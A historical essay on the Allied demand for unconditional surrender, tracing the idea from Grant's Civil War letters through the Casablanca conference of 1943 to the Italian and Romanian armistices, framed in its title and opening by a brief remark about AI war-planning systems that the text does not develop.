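# Unconditional surrender as a demand for ending wars, and as an instruction to AI war planners

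## What does it mean to demand unconditional surrender?

In an unconditional surrender, the winner makes no binding promise to the loser about what will follow. The idea is as old as siege warfare, but the phrase became famous on 24 January 1943, when President Franklin Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, told reporters at Casablanca in Morocco that they would accept nothing less from Germany, Italy and Japan. Historians still argue about whether the Casablanca demand lengthened the Second World War, and about how Japan's emperor kept his throne despite it. An AI system that plans military operations needs some condition for treating a war as finished, and a commander might well specify the enemy's total submission.

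In the law of war, an individual soldier can surrender by putting up his hands, throwing away his rifle or waving a white flag. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines this as a one-sided act, and adds that it is always unconditional because it does not depend on any agreement between the two sides. A capitulation is an agreement between commanders on how a force or a fortress will stop fighting. It usually carries terms, which are promises or limits that the winner accepts in return for the loser's surrender. An armistice is also an agreement, but it stops the fighting and leaves the political settlement for later.

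By these definitions, "unconditional surrender" is nearly redundant for a single soldier. For an army, it means that the winner has refused to agree to any written terms. The lawyers' definition hardly helps with a whole country, because a government can't surrender by raising its hands as a soldier can.

People in the 1940s also used the word "terms" for orders that bound only the loser. In January 1945 a member of Parliament asked whether the Allies had settled the terms they would impose after an unconditional surrender. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, saw no contradiction in the question and replied that an Allied commission was considering them, according to Hansard (1945), the official record of Parliament.

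People have used the phrase for three different things. One is a refusal to negotiate before the enemy surrenders. In a speech of January 1945, printed in Hansard (1945), Churchill ruled out any negotiation with Germany or Japan until they had formally surrendered. He argued that the Allies would otherwise have to go through every painful detail of the settlement with an enemy who was still armed.

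Another meaning is a surrender without a contract, which concerns what the winner owes afterwards. Churchill had explained a year earlier that the victors would have "a free hand", and that Germany could not invoke the Atlantic Charter, the Anglo-American statement of war aims of 1941, to block changes to its borders (Hansard, 1944). A winner can refuse to talk and still announce publicly how it intends to behave, or talk for weeks without signing any promise.

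In its most far-reaching sense, a demand for unconditional surrender is a demand for full authority over the defeated state, including the power to dismiss its ministers, change its laws and run its towns. By contrast, when a garrison surrenders without agreed terms, it hands over only its troops and guns, and its government carries on as before. In *Unconditional Surrender*, a US Army monograph, Thomas Shoffner finds the claim to full authority in the surrender documents of 1945, which demanded an immediate end to fighting, the loss of all means to resist, and the supremacy of Allied authority.

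Unconditional surrender does not free the winner from the laws of war. Those laws apply with or without a surrender agreement, so they still protect an enemy who surrenders without one. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing or wounding an enemy who has laid down his arms and "surrendered at discretion", the old siege term for surrendering without conditions.

When Athens took the island of Melos in 416 BC, it killed the men and enslaved the women and children. The military historian Hew Strachan notes in *How Do Wars End?* that such treatment was far from unusual in the ancient world. By the end of the eighteenth century, prisoners were acquiring a status of their own, with a claim to food, shelter and an eventual return home, and the Hague conventions of 1899 and 1907 embodied that principle. Churchill spoke of conscience instead, saying in a speech reported by Time that unconditional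 surrender "gives the enemy no rights, but it relieves us from no duty." This was about right as a description of the German state's future position, but too sweeping as a statement of law, because captured German soldiers did have rights, whatever their government had or had not signed.

### Grant at Fort Donelson and Appomattox

Roosevelt credited the phrase to Ulysses Grant, a Union general in the American Civil War. In February 1862 Grant was besieging Fort Donelson, which guarded the Cumberland River in Tennessee. The Confederates tried to break out on the 15th and failed. Their two senior generals escaped that night, leaving Simon Buckner, an old friend of Grant's, in command. Before dawn Buckner proposed an armistice until noon so that commissioners could agree on terms. Grant replied, "No terms except unconditional and immediate surrender can be accepted," according to the National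 Park Service's *Dover Hotel (Surrender House)*. He added that he proposed to attack at once.

The American Battlefield Trust's *Ulysses S. Grant* traces Grant's formula to Andrew Foote, the naval officer who had taken nearby Fort Henry a few days before, and to Grant's subordinate Charles Smith, who read Buckner's note first and advised giving the rebels no terms. Grant also believed he was answering Gideon Pillow, one of the generals who had fled and a man he despised. Buckner thought for the rest of his life that Grant would have written a kinder letter if he had known who was in command.

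Buckner called the demand "ungenerous and unchivalrous" but accepted it the same morning. In his report two days later, he explained that his men were exhausted and short of ammunition, and that refusing would have led to a massacre that gained nothing. Grant had made him no promises, but Buckner could see what would happen within hours if he refused.

Grant treated the men who surrendered more mildly than his letter suggested. Officers kept their sidearms and private property, and soldiers kept their clothing and blankets, though Union troops pillaged the camps despite Grant's efforts to stop them. Grant offered Buckner some of his own money. Some 13,000 prisoners went north to hastily converted camps, where they suffered badly from the weather, and most went home in an exchange that September.

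The American Battlefield Trust credits Grant with forcing three enemy armies to surrender unconditionally, but only the surrender at Donelson meets the strict definition. At Vicksburg in July 1863, Grant first made the same demand, then released the garrison on parole, a pledge not to fight again. Shoffner quotes his explanation, which was mostly practical. If Grant had insisted on unconditional surrender, he would have had to ship more than 30,000 prisoners up the Mississippi.

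By April 1865 Grant had cornered the main Confederate army, under Robert E. Lee, near the Virginia village of Appomattox Court House. There he gave terms in the full sense. His letter to Lee, which Fordham University reproduces, let officers keep their side-arms, horses and baggage. It also let every man go home, "not to be disturbed by United States authority" as long as he kept his parole and obeyed the law. That clause limited what the winner could do later, and an unconditional surrender sets no such limit. Grant recalls in *The Memoirs of General Ulysses S. Grant* that he also let ordinary soldiers who owned a horse or mule take the animal home to put in a crop.

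Roosevelt remembered this differently. At a press conference in July 1944, a reporter asked whether the demand still stood, and the president answered with a story, recorded in *Excerpts from the Press Conference in Honolulu* (Roosevelt, 1944). In his version, Lee asks for terms at Appomattox, and Grant says "unconditional surrender" until Lee gives in, and only afterward hands out food and lets the officers keep their horses for the spring plowing. In fact, Grant wrote out his terms and made the promise about the horses before Lee wrote his acceptance.

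Roosevelt wanted the generosity of Appomattox without the contract, so his mistaken account placed the generosity after the surrender, as a gift. Lee had written terms, but a loser who accepts Roosevelt's version has to trust the winner's character.

### The armistice of 1918

The Allies also saw a warning in their own victory a generation earlier. In January 1918 President Woodrow Wilson set out Fourteen Points as a basis for peace. The German government asked for an armistice on that basis in the autumn and signed one on 11 November. Strachan points out that the German army was then still in France, intact and claiming to be undefeated.

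This gave rise to the false legend of the *Dolchstoß*, the stab in the back. As the Australian War Memorial's *Terms of surrender* explains, many Germans could not believe they had lost while their armies stood on foreign soil, so they blamed weak politicians in Berlin. Nationalists also accused socialists and Jews of betrayal, and Hitler used the story heavily in his rise to power. In fact, the army's own high command had pressed the government to seek an armistice at the end of September 1918.

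Germans who accepted that they had surrendered could still object that they had done so relying on the promises in Wilson's Fourteen Points, and that the Treaty of Versailles had broken those promises. The Spectator (1944) complained that Germany had treated the Points as a charter of rights ever since, and for that reason it opposed making any new promises. Churchill made the same argument to Parliament.

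These two complaints call for different remedies. A surrender without a contract answers the charge of broken promises, because the victors make none. It does not by itself counter the belief that the army was never beaten. To do that, the Allies needed a defeat that Germans could see, with foreign troops in their streets, and they needed generals as well as politicians to sign the surrender. Roosevelt had this in mind in Honolulu when he said that practically all Germans denied having surrendered in the last war, and that this time they would know it.

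Strachan finds that the Allies' motives for demanding unconditional surrender concerned the past as much as the future. He quotes the political scientist Paul Kecskemeti, who wrote that the Allies set out to end the war by doing whatever would have prevented it. But Strachan does not accept that the peace treaties after the First World War made a second war inevitable. If he is right, the mistake of 1918 that the Allies were correcting explains only part of what went wrong.

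### Armies surrender, and states sometimes do

An army can give up while its country fights on. Prussia destroyed Napoleon III's army at Sedan in 1870 and the emperor was deposed, but the French kept fighting. The Soviet Union lost three million men in the second half of 1941 and did not come to terms. Only one Confederate army surrendered at Appomattox. The National Archives' *Articles of Agreement Relating to the Surrender of the Army* notes that the Confederate government had already fled and that other commanders had to surrender their forces one by one. President Andrew Johnson did not declare the war over until August 1866, sixteen months after Appomattox.

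Strachan describes unconditional surrender as an attempt to combine the military act and the political decision. Germany in May 1945 shows how far it succeeded. Hitler killed himself on 30 April, leaving Admiral Karl Dönitz as his successor. The Allies had agreed that a commander could accept the surrender of the forces directly facing him as a purely military matter. A wider surrender required someone with authority over all of Germany's forces and government, and representatives of all the main Allies had to be present.

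Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery applied the rule on 3 May, when a German delegation offered to surrender to him three armies that were fighting the Soviets. He told the delegation that those armies should surrender to the Soviets. The next day the Germans offered to surrender their forces in north-west Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands, and he accepted.

At Reims in France, General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme Allied commander in the west, refused to discuss anything with Dönitz's envoys. He suspected them of stalling so that more Germans could escape westwards, and he threatened to close his lines to refugees. General Alfred Jodl signed the surrender early on 7 May, and the fighting was to stop late on 8 May. The Soviet representative signed without instructions and soon afterwards received orders by telegram to sign nothing. Stalin insisted on a second ceremony in Berlin on the night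 of 8 May.

Both documents were military surrenders, signed by German officers for the High Command. A clause left room for the Allies to impose a general instrument of surrender on Germany as a whole later. Neither document transferred the government of the country. The Allies arrested Dönitz and his ministers on 23 May. On 5 June 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France declared that Germany had no central government capable of keeping order or carrying out their demands, and they assumed supreme authority, including the powers of local councils. They stated that this did not annex Germany. No German signed the declaration. Strictly speaking, then, the German armed forces surrendered unconditionally, and the Allies took over the German state by their own declaration.

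### The war in January 1943

All that was a long way off when Roosevelt and Churchill met at Casablanca. The New Zealand Press Association's *Unconditional Surrender Of Axis* (1943) described a "markedly favourable turn of events" at the end of 1942. American and British troops had landed in French North Africa in November. The Office of the Historian's *Transcript of Press Conference* records Churchill announcing that the British Eighth Army had taken Tripoli, after following the German commander Erwin Rommel 1,500 miles from Alamein in Egypt. Stalin had declined to attend because he was directing an offensive along the whole Soviet front, where the Red Army had trapped a German army at Stalingrad. In the Pacific, the Japanese were about to give up the island of Guadalcanal.

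But Germany still held most of Europe and Japan most of South-East Asia, and German submarines were still sinking Allied ships in the Atlantic at a rate that alarmed London. In 1945 Churchill called it a time of "comparative weakness and lack of success". Grant could have stormed Buckner's fort on the morning he wrote to him, but the Western Allies did not yet have an army on the European mainland, and Jodl did not sign the German surrender until more than two years later.

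## How did the Allies come to adopt the demand in 1943?

Officials in Washington had discussed demanding unconditional surrender in 1942, before Roosevelt announced the demand to reporters at Casablanca. Churchill himself proposed a public statement six days before that press conference and then corrected a draft of it by hand. The conference papers contradict most of the popular story, in which Roosevelt thought of Grant while talking to reporters, the phrase slipped out, and an astonished Churchill had to go along with it.

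### From Washington to Casablanca

In 1942 a State Department subcommittee on security problems was already planning for the peace. Norman Davis, a veteran diplomat, chaired it, and its members included Army and Navy representatives. Late that year it concluded that the Allies should impose unconditional surrender on Germany and Japan but might negotiate with Italy. Davis passed the early conclusions to Roosevelt informally, but the subcommittee never made a formal recommendation. Maurice Matloff describes its work in a footnote to the US Army's official history of the war, a chapter of which is online as ibiblio's *Casablanca*. *The Casablanca Conference*, by Paul Sparrow, a director of Roosevelt's presidential library, dates the idea to May 1942 and credits it to American military leaders. Since officers sat on Davis's subcommittee, the two accounts may describe the same discussions.

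Matloff calls Davis's influence on the president a moot point. Roosevelt rarely told his advisers what he wanted after the war. According to Barnes's *Architects of Occupation*, a history of American planning for postwar Japan, Roosevelt hoped the State Department would give him a range of plans to choose from. He may have taken the demand for unconditional surrender from those plans, but he could easily have arrived at it himself, since he had promised Americans "absolute victory" the day after Pearl Harbor.

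On 7 January 1943, two days before he left Washington, Roosevelt told the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, that he intended to support unconditional surrender as the basic Allied aim. According to the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers*, they also discussed his travel arrangements, relations with the Soviet Union, possible operations in Asia, the Mediterranean and Europe, and the political situation in French North Africa.

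Churchill made his proposal on 18 January, when he and Roosevelt met with their military chiefs. Roosevelt had turned to the press arrangements and suggested a group photograph. Churchill said they should also release a statement that the United Nations, as the Allies called themselves, would fight to the bitter end, "neither party relaxing in its efforts" until Germany and Japan had surrendered unconditionally. He wanted to consult his colleagues in London first. In the minutes, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff have published, the next speaker asks for news of General Charles de Gaulle, the leader of the Fighting French, and nobody returns to the subject of surrender.

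Churchill had left Italy out to keep open the possibility of a separate peace. The conference was then settling on an invasion of Sicily, partly in the hope of forcing Italy out of the war. On 20 January Churchill told the War Cabinet, the small group of ministers who directed Britain's war, about the planned statement. They replied the next day that the demand should cover Italy as well.

A typed draft of the statement survives among Roosevelt's papers, with corrections in his and Churchill's handwriting. The typed text calls for unconditional surrender "by Germany and Japan", and Churchill wrote in "Italy" after "Germany". The U.S. State Department's *Draft Statement to the Press* says he undoubtedly did this after hearing from London. He also added "and subjugation" where the draft spoke of destroying a philosophy based on the conquest of other peoples.

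Ministers a thousand miles from the conference insisted on a final demand that was harsher on Italy than Davis's subcommittee had advised or Churchill had proposed.

Roosevelt and Churchill had planned to meet the press at noon on 22 January, but Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, persuaded Roosevelt to wait because the two leaders had not agreed on the exact statement. Hopkins listed the questions still to be settled, none of which concerned the surrender formula: whether to mention the invitation to Stalin, what to say about the Southwest Pacific, and how to handle de Gaulle, who was just arriving.

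Roosevelt then dictated a revised version as notes for himself. In that text, which the U.S. State Department printed as *President Roosevelt's Press Conference Notes*, the demand names all three countries. On 24 January, about 40 British and American war correspondents sat on the grass in front of him. Photographs show him holding a document, which the State Department's editors presume was these notes.

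Roosevelt told the reporters that he didn't think he and Churchill had ever put down on paper their determination to eliminate "German and Japanese war power". In fact they had, and he was probably holding the paper as he spoke. He then told the story about Grant, which does not appear in the notes. After it he included Italy, speaking of "German, Japanese and Italian war power". This change in wording reflected Italy's late addition.

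Churchill spoke next. According to the transcript published by the Office of the Historian, he agreed with everything the president had said. He ended by promising to fight on until the Allies had obtained the unconditional surrender of "the criminal forces" that had started the war.

### Was Churchill surprised?

Matloff, citing Churchill's memoirs, writes that Roosevelt's announcement of the demand astonished Churchill, and concludes that Roosevelt had not warned him that it would come that day. Sparrow calls the story of Churchill's surprise "simply not true".

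They are partly arguing about different things. Churchill had proposed announcing the policy and had corrected the wording, so he can't have been surprised by it, though he could still have been surprised by the timing. Roosevelt had since turned the joint statement Churchill worked on into his own speaking notes.

Sparrow offers two other suggestions about what may have startled Churchill. One is that Roosevelt included Italy, which is hard to believe because Churchill himself had written "Italy" into the draft. The other is that Roosevelt broke off from a formal statement to tell a folksy story about Ulysses S. Grant, the Civil War general. This seems more likely, and it would also explain how the legend of an improvised policy began. As far as anyone can tell from his notes, Roosevelt improvised the story about Grant but not the policy.

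The papers don't show which of the two men first raised the idea with the other. Roosevelt had mentioned it in Washington eleven days before Churchill proposed the statement, so he probably brought it with him. But the two leaders spent hours together, alone or over meals, and on their first night at Casablanca they stayed up until three in the morning. The U.S. State Department editors found no record of what was said in several of these conversations. Churchill may have been repeating the president's idea on 18 January, or the two may have worked it out together over dinner.

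Neither Stalin nor Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese leader, was there to be consulted. Roosevelt told the reporters there was "no question" that the other Allies had the same purposes, although he admitted that they had not all met. Britain and the United States therefore announced the coalition's most important war aim on their own, and the other members came to accept it later.

### Why Roosevelt and Churchill wanted it

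Historians have had to work out the reasons for the demand from what else was happening at the time and from what Roosevelt and Churchill said afterwards, because nobody at Casablanca wrote a paper setting them out.

Stalin had been pressing Roosevelt and Churchill to land troops in France and draw German forces away from the Soviet front. At Casablanca, General George Marshall, the US Army chief of staff, argued for a major landing in northern France in 1943. His British counterpart, Sir Alan Brooke, replied that the Allies would have no more than 23 divisions for it by mid-September and should count on 1944 instead. Marshall gave way, which meant that Stalin would not get the landing he wanted that year.

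The invasion of Sicily would also need warships that were escorting supply convoys to northern Russia. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, expected to stop those convoys from about 14 June. Churchill thought Stalin was entitled to know their plans, but wanted the message to make clear that these were intentions, not promises.

Roosevelt and Churchill could immediately promise Stalin that they would fight Germany to the finish, whereas an invasion would require landing craft. Matloff thinks the promise might have helped to reassure the Soviets, who were bound to be disappointed. It may not have comforted Stalin much. By Sparrow's figure, nearly four million German troops were deep inside his country, and announcing the demand at a press conference in Morocco did not draw any of them away.

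The Americans also needed reassurance that Britain would help fight Japan. King complained that the Allies were using only 15 percent of their resources against Japan, while the British wanted to do little more than contain the Japanese until Germany was beaten. On 17 January Marshall warned that unless the Allies mounted a campaign to retake Burma, a crisis in the Pacific might force the United States to withdraw from its commitments in Europe. Churchill proposed his statement the next day. Its phrase "neither party relaxing" publicly committed Britain to the war against Japan and the United States to the war against Germany. The minutes do not connect the two events, but the timing suggests that Churchill had Marshall's warning in mind.

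Both leaders also remembered the 1918 armistice and the German complaint that the victors had broken Wilson's promises. In Matloff's reading, Roosevelt wanted friends and enemies to understand that this time there would be no negotiated peace, and no new Fourteen Points from which the losers could extract "escape clauses".

The demand also let the Allies put off arguing with each other about the peace. Roosevelt had wanted to postpone territorial questions from the beginning of the war. In May 1942 he intervened in treaty negotiations to oppose guaranteeing territory to the Soviet Union, which Churchill was willing to do.

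Roosevelt and Churchill also disagreed about the future of empires. On his way to Casablanca, Roosevelt stopped at Bathurst in British-ruled Gambia, where the poverty strengthened his belief that the age of empires had to end. In the Far East, the British mainly wanted to recover the imperial territories they had lost to Japan. The two governments could agree that Japan must surrender unconditionally without discussing who would then govern colonies such as Malaya.

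Matloff thinks the formula was vague enough for all the Allies to accept and specific enough to prevent quarrels over surrender terms, but that it concealed how far apart their aims were. This was a drawback, though he leaves open whether anything else would have held such a strange alliance together. He also guesses that Roosevelt was already looking ahead to the peace conference. Roosevelt hoped to arrive there "uncommitted and disinterested", as Wilson had wished to do, and to avoid Wilson's mistakes.

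The main evidence that Roosevelt wanted to rally opinion at home is how he handled the press. He invited the correspondents to call the conference the "unconditional surrender" meeting, which gave them a headline for ten days of talks whose military results had to stay secret. Churchill asked them to give people at home a picture of unity. The coverage pleased even some of Roosevelt's opponents. William Allen White, a Republican newspaper editor, wrote, "We, who hate your gaudy guts, salute you." But White was admiring the boldness of the whole expedition, so his praise is weak evidence that the demand itself won anyone over.

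### Philosophies and populations

Roosevelt told the reporters that the demand did not mean destroying the populations of Germany, Italy or Japan, but destroying the belief in "conquest and the subjugation of other people" that guided those countries. He had planned this explanation, since a version of it was already in the typed draft. Newspapers carried it along with the demand, though not always accurately. *Allies' War Plans for 1943*, a report preserved by Papers Past, described the target as the enemy's "philosophy of hate and fear".

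Roosevelt repeated the demand in a radio address on 12 February. He said enemy propagandists were predicting that the Allies would fall out after winning, in the hope that the Axis could "settle with one or two at a time". He answered that the Allies would deal with an Axis government or "any Axis factions" only on the basis of unconditional surrender. In the excerpts reproduced as WW2DB's *Casablanca Conference Announcement* (1943), he says the Allies mean no harm to the common people of the Axis nations but intend to punish their "guilty, barbaric leaders" in full.

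These assurances were not binding promises, so they did not contradict the demand. Ordinary Germans who believed Roosevelt had less reason to fear defeat, but the German leaders, who had the power to surrender, had more. His reference to "factions" also ruled out a bargain with any group that might overthrow those leaders.

Roosevelt's explanation was gentler in tone than the bare demand, but its aim of destroying a philosophy implied a much longer job. An army could not hand over a philosophy as it could its guns, so the Allies, if they were serious, would have to stay in the defeated countries after the fighting ended and exercise some control over government, schools and newspapers. Roosevelt did not spell this out in early 1943.

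### A military objective without a military study

Between Roosevelt's remark on 7 January and the end of the conference, neither the Army staff nor the Joint Staff studied how unconditional surrender would affect the conduct of the war. Matloff calls this a striking example of how poorly the White House and the military staffs understood each other. The Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint British and American body that directed strategy, did not discuss the demand's significance either. As far as Matloff could tell, only the British War Cabinet formally discussed the policy at the time, and its known contribution was to extend the demand to a third country.

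The staffs were diligent and careful. They calculated that taking Sicily and the North African coast would free about 225 ships for use elsewhere, and that the Atlantic convoys were short of 65 escorts. On 23 January, Roosevelt and Churchill went through the chiefs' report paragraph by paragraph. Churchill asked them to write "U-boats" instead of "submarines", which he thought dignified the German vessels. The same men could have asked whether demanding unconditional surrender would make the Germans fight longer, or who would have the authority to surrender if the enemy's government collapsed. But Roosevelt had presented the demand as policy, and the chiefs were reluctant to raise political questions.

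Matloff writes that the American planners treated unconditional surrender as a military objective because it suited their existing preference for a concentrated, decisive war. It gave them a definite goal to reach as quickly as possible, much like outright victory in their peacetime war games. From then on it was the basic premise of all their planning against Germany and Japan.

Before Casablanca, Roosevelt had often overruled his military advisers on political grounds, and sent troops to North Africa against their advice. The planners were probably glad of a freer hand afterward, but Matloff finds that it did not satisfy them for long. They had to negotiate the details of the offensive with the British and later the Soviets, largely without consistent guidance from the president, and those details affected the political settlement. As the war went on, the planners began to insist that no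 problem in grand strategy was "strictly military", and they sought closer contact with the White House and the State Department.

The Allies' stated objective changed during 1943. On 17 January, the day before Churchill made his proposal, American planners at Casablanca wrote that the ultimate objective was to bring the war to "a successful conclusion at the earliest practicable date". Their paper is in the Joint Staff's *The Casablanca Conference*. Later in 1943, the Combined Chiefs stated in the U.S. State Department's *Basic Policies for the Next United States-British Staff Conference* that their overall objective was to bring about the unconditional surrender of the Axis powers "at the earliest possible date".

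The later wording settled what would count as success, which the earlier wording had left open to argument, but it kept the instruction to finish quickly. The chiefs had no study to consult about which should take priority if the Allies had to choose between an earlier peace and an unconditional surrender.

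## How was the demand applied to Italy and the smaller Axis states?

The Allies had to choose between a quick peace and an unconditional surrender only six months after Casablanca. On 25 July 1943, two weeks after Allied troops landed in Sicily, King Victor Emmanuel III dismissed Benito Mussolini, had him arrested and appointed Marshal Pietro Badoglio to head the government. Over the next eighteen months Italy and then Germany's smaller allies left the war by signing armistices. The Allies called Italy's surrender unconditional, though they had discussed conditions with an Italian general beforehand.

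### From Mussolini's fall to the armistice

Defense Media Network quotes Roosevelt saying publicly that the terms for Italy were unconditional surrender, the same as for Germany and Japan. Privately, he had told Churchill that they should get as close to unconditional surrender as they could and then treat the Italians well. Eisenhower, who then commanded Allied forces in the Mediterranean, wanted a short list of military conditions that he could hand to any Italian who asked for an armistice. Roosevelt and Churchill approved such a list by the end of July, and a telegram in the Office of the Historian's *Roosevelt Papers* authorized him to use it on 1 August.

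The "short terms" required Italy to stop fighting, hand over its fleet, aircraft and Allied prisoners, open all its territory to Allied forces, and accept military government wherever Eisenhower thought it necessary. Political, economic and financial conditions would follow later, and the terms did not include the phrase "unconditional surrender". The US Army's official history, Garland and Smyth's *Sicily and the Surrender of Italy* (1993), prints them in an appendix, *Short (Military) Terms in General Eisenhower's Possession on 6 August 1943*.

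The British preferred a much longer document that included the political and economic clauses. They feared that an Italian government might sign the military part and then refuse the rest. The American chiefs complained that these "long terms" didn't mention unconditional surrender, so the British added it.

Meanwhile Badoglio had announced that the war would continue. He hoped to end it together with Hitler, or at least with Hitler's consent. The king's council did not decide to approach the Allies until 31 July. Garland and Smyth's *The QUADRANT Conference and the Quebec Memorandum* describes how the first envoy, Blasco D'Ajeta, met the British ambassador in Lisbon on 4 August. He recited the positions of the German units in Italy from memory and pleaded for help, but he had no power to negotiate. Churchill noted that D'Ajeta never mentioned peace terms.

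A second envoy, in Tangier, did offer to negotiate. On 13 August the British told him that Italy must first put itself in Allied hands, and that the Allies would then state terms providing for "an honourable capitulation". Churchill approved of this position but was uneasy about it, and warned Eden that harping on unconditional surrender with no prospect of mercy might "lead to no surrender at all".

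Two days later General Giuseppe Castellano arrived at the British embassy in Madrid under a false name. When the ambassador asked about the Allied demand, Castellano replied that Italy would accept unconditional surrender "provided we can join the Allies in fighting the Germans", which was itself a condition. The Combined Chiefs of Staff, meeting at Quebec, also attached conditions. On 17 August they authorized Eisenhower to accept Italy's unconditional surrender on the short terms, and to soften those terms in proportion to the help Italy gave against Germany. Two of Eisenhower's officers presented this offer to Castellano in Lisbon on 19 August, and Castellano signed the short terms in Sicily on 3 September.

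Eisenhower had orders not to reveal his invasion plans, so Badoglio expected the armistice announcement on about 12 or 15 September. But Eisenhower meant to announce it on the evening of 8 September, a few hours before his troops landed at Salerno, south of Naples. When Badoglio tried to postpone the announcement that day, Eisenhower threatened to "publish to the world full record of this affair" (quoted in Garland and Smyth, *The Surrender*). Some of Badoglio's colleagues urged the king to disown the whole negotiation. The king decided it was too late to change sides again, and Badoglio read the announcement on Rome radio at 7.45 p.m., an hour late.

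Eisenhower had by then broadcast that the Italian government had surrendered its armed forces unconditionally and that he had granted it an armistice. He also promised Allied support to all Italians who helped to drive out the Germans. Italy still had about 1.7 million men in some sixty divisions, but Badoglio was vaguer and gave them no clear order to fight their former German allies. He and the king fled Rome before dawn, and the Germans disarmed most of the army within days.

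### Did the formula let the Germans in?

Critics of the demand argue that the Allies quibbled over surrender while Hitler filled Italy with troops. Defense Media Network reports that nine German divisions were in place about two weeks after Mussolini's fall, while the Allies suffered from "order and counter-order". *The situation deteriorates*, on Comando Supremo, a website about Italy's part in the war, gives the same number but dates their arrival between 26 July and 17 August. This slower timetable fits better with Garland and Smyth's estimate that Rommel had moved about half of his new army group into northern Italy by 13 August.

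The order of events in *Dissolution of the Rome-Berlin Axis*, Garland and Smyth's chapter on the first week, poses a problem for the critics. The German high command had prepared a plan in May in case Italy's government changed, and it issued its first movement orders on the night of 26 July. German paratroopers began landing near Rome on 28 July. On 31 July an Italian general stopped the German 44th Infantry Division at the Brenner Pass, the main railway route through the Alps. The Italians could have kept refusing, at the risk of a battle. But Badoglio still hoped that Hitler would join him in making peace, and on 1 August the Italian command let the division through.

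By 2 August German troops were entering Italy in strength. The next day the German high command named more divisions it was sending into the north, including two SS armoured divisions, and the Italians did not object. D'Ajeta had his first conversation in Lisbon on 4 August. The Allies could hardly have kept the Germans out of the Brenner by offering Badoglio better terms, because he had not yet asked for any when they began arriving in strength.

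The Allies might have tempted Badoglio by announcing generous terms at once, as Eisenhower wanted. Badoglio had heard a fairly mild offer three days before he gave way at the Brenner, when Allied radio offered Italians immediate peace under "honourable conditions" on 29 July. But Roosevelt had given a tougher speech the day before, which muddied the message, so Badoglio's response doesn't clearly show how he would have reacted to generous terms alone.

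The critics' case is stronger for August. D'Ajeta spoke on 4 August, and nine days passed before either envoy got a reply. Nobody told Eisenhower about the first two missions, so his planners did not see D'Ajeta's list of German units while they were considering a landing near Naples. On 26 August, when Castellano was already discussing the short terms, Roosevelt agreed that Eisenhower should use the long terms in any further talks. Harold Macmillan, the British minister in Algiers, protested that the coming invasion was so risky that the Allies should not jeopardize an armistice.

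Even so, a faster reply could have had only a limited effect, because the Allies had no troops on the mainland until 3 September. Eisenhower had set the date of the Salerno landing on 16 August, before his officers met Castellano. The Italians wanted an Allied army near Rome to protect them from the Germans, and Eisenhower could not have supplied one in August, whatever the surrender terms were.

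The Italians also kept asking for German troops. On 15 August, the day Castellano reached Madrid, Italian generals at a conference near Bologna asked for twelve German divisions, nine of them for the centre and south, according to the British general Harold Alexander's official despatch, printed in the Gazette. According to *The Surrender Preliminaries*, another of Garland and Smyth's chapters, the Italian army chief, Mario Roatta, did not know about Castellano's mission and believed that he needed German help to repel an invasion. The Allies probably wasted a week or two in August, but Hitler's suspicion and Badoglio's hesitation account for most of the German build-up.

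### The long terms and the new co-belligerent

After the armistice, Eisenhower wanted whatever help the Italians could still give. Italian cruisers were carrying Allied troops to Corsica, and he planned to use Italian divisions to guard ports, although under the armistice he was supposed to disarm them. Garland and Smyth write in *The Second Capitulation* that he urged his superiors to delay the long terms and to leave out the unconditional surrender formula. He thought he had to either strengthen the king's government or remove it and find the staff to run Italy himself, and he strongly preferred to strengthen it.

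Roosevelt agreed on 23 September to treat Italy as a co-belligerent, a country fighting the same enemy without being an ally. In return, Italy had to declare war on Germany and promise its people a free choice of government after the war. Roosevelt also told Eisenhower to hold back the long terms, but two days later Churchill, with Stalin's support, persuaded him to change his mind.

Badoglio signed the long terms aboard a British battleship at Malta on 29 September. Under the first article of WW2DB's *Armistice with Italy, Instrument of Surrender* (1943), Italy's forces "surrender unconditionally". Eisenhower then handed Badoglio a letter acknowledging that events had superseded several clauses and that the Allies might modify the terms depending on how far Italy cooperated. In November the Allies amended the document, including a change to the preamble, reproduced by WW2DB, that made Badoglio's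 acceptance of the conditions unconditional. The same preamble called them the terms on which the Allies were "prepared to suspend hostilities", so long as Italy complied. The Allies kept the long terms secret until November 1945.

The Allies promised Italy very little in writing. They agreed to stop fighting it and offered better treatment in return for help, but they alone would judge whether Italy had earned it. In practice, the king kept his throne and Badoglio kept his office. This was a large concession, since Roosevelt had described the demand as part of a war on Fascist philosophy. The king still resisted declaring war on Germany until 13 October 1943, and he objected to letting Italians choose their form of government, which they did in 1946 by voting to abolish the monarchy.

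Italy's surrender gave the Allies the Italian fleet and let them enter the ports of Taranto and Brindisi, where there were no Germans. Ayres's 1958 review, *Concluding a War*, therefore goes too far in calling any Italian surrender meaningless while German armies fought on in the country. But the Allies did not gain the Italian army, and they were still fighting in Italy in the spring of 1945.

### The satellites

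Roosevelt and Churchill did not name Romania, Hungary, Bulgaria or Finland at Casablanca, and the Allies disagreed about whether the demand covered these Axis satellites. Hungary was the first to test the demand, when an envoy secretly told the British ambassador to Turkey in September 1943 that Hungary would surrender unconditionally once Allied troops reached its border. No Allied troops came near the border before Germany occupied Hungary in March 1944.

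By then British and American diplomats wanted to exempt the satellites from the demand, hoping to detach them from Germany, and the Soviet government was willing. Roosevelt would not give up the principle, but in April 1944 he told his secretary of state, Cordell Hull, that the Allies would have to make exceptions when applying it to particular countries. In May the three governments publicly warned the satellites that the consequences would be worse the longer they fought, but did not mention unconditional surrender.

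Romania had the most to offer the Allies. King Michael arrested its dictator, Ion Antonescu, on 23 August 1944 and turned the army against the Germans. Under the armistice of 12 September, Romania acknowledged its defeat, gave up Bessarabia and northern Bukovina to the Soviet Union, and agreed to pay $300 million in goods. It also had to provide at least twelve divisions against Germany and Hungary. In return, the Allies agreed that it should recover Transylvania, or most of it, from Hungary, subject to the final peace settlement. The Casablanca demand was supposed to rule out this kind of promise to a defeated enemy about its borders.

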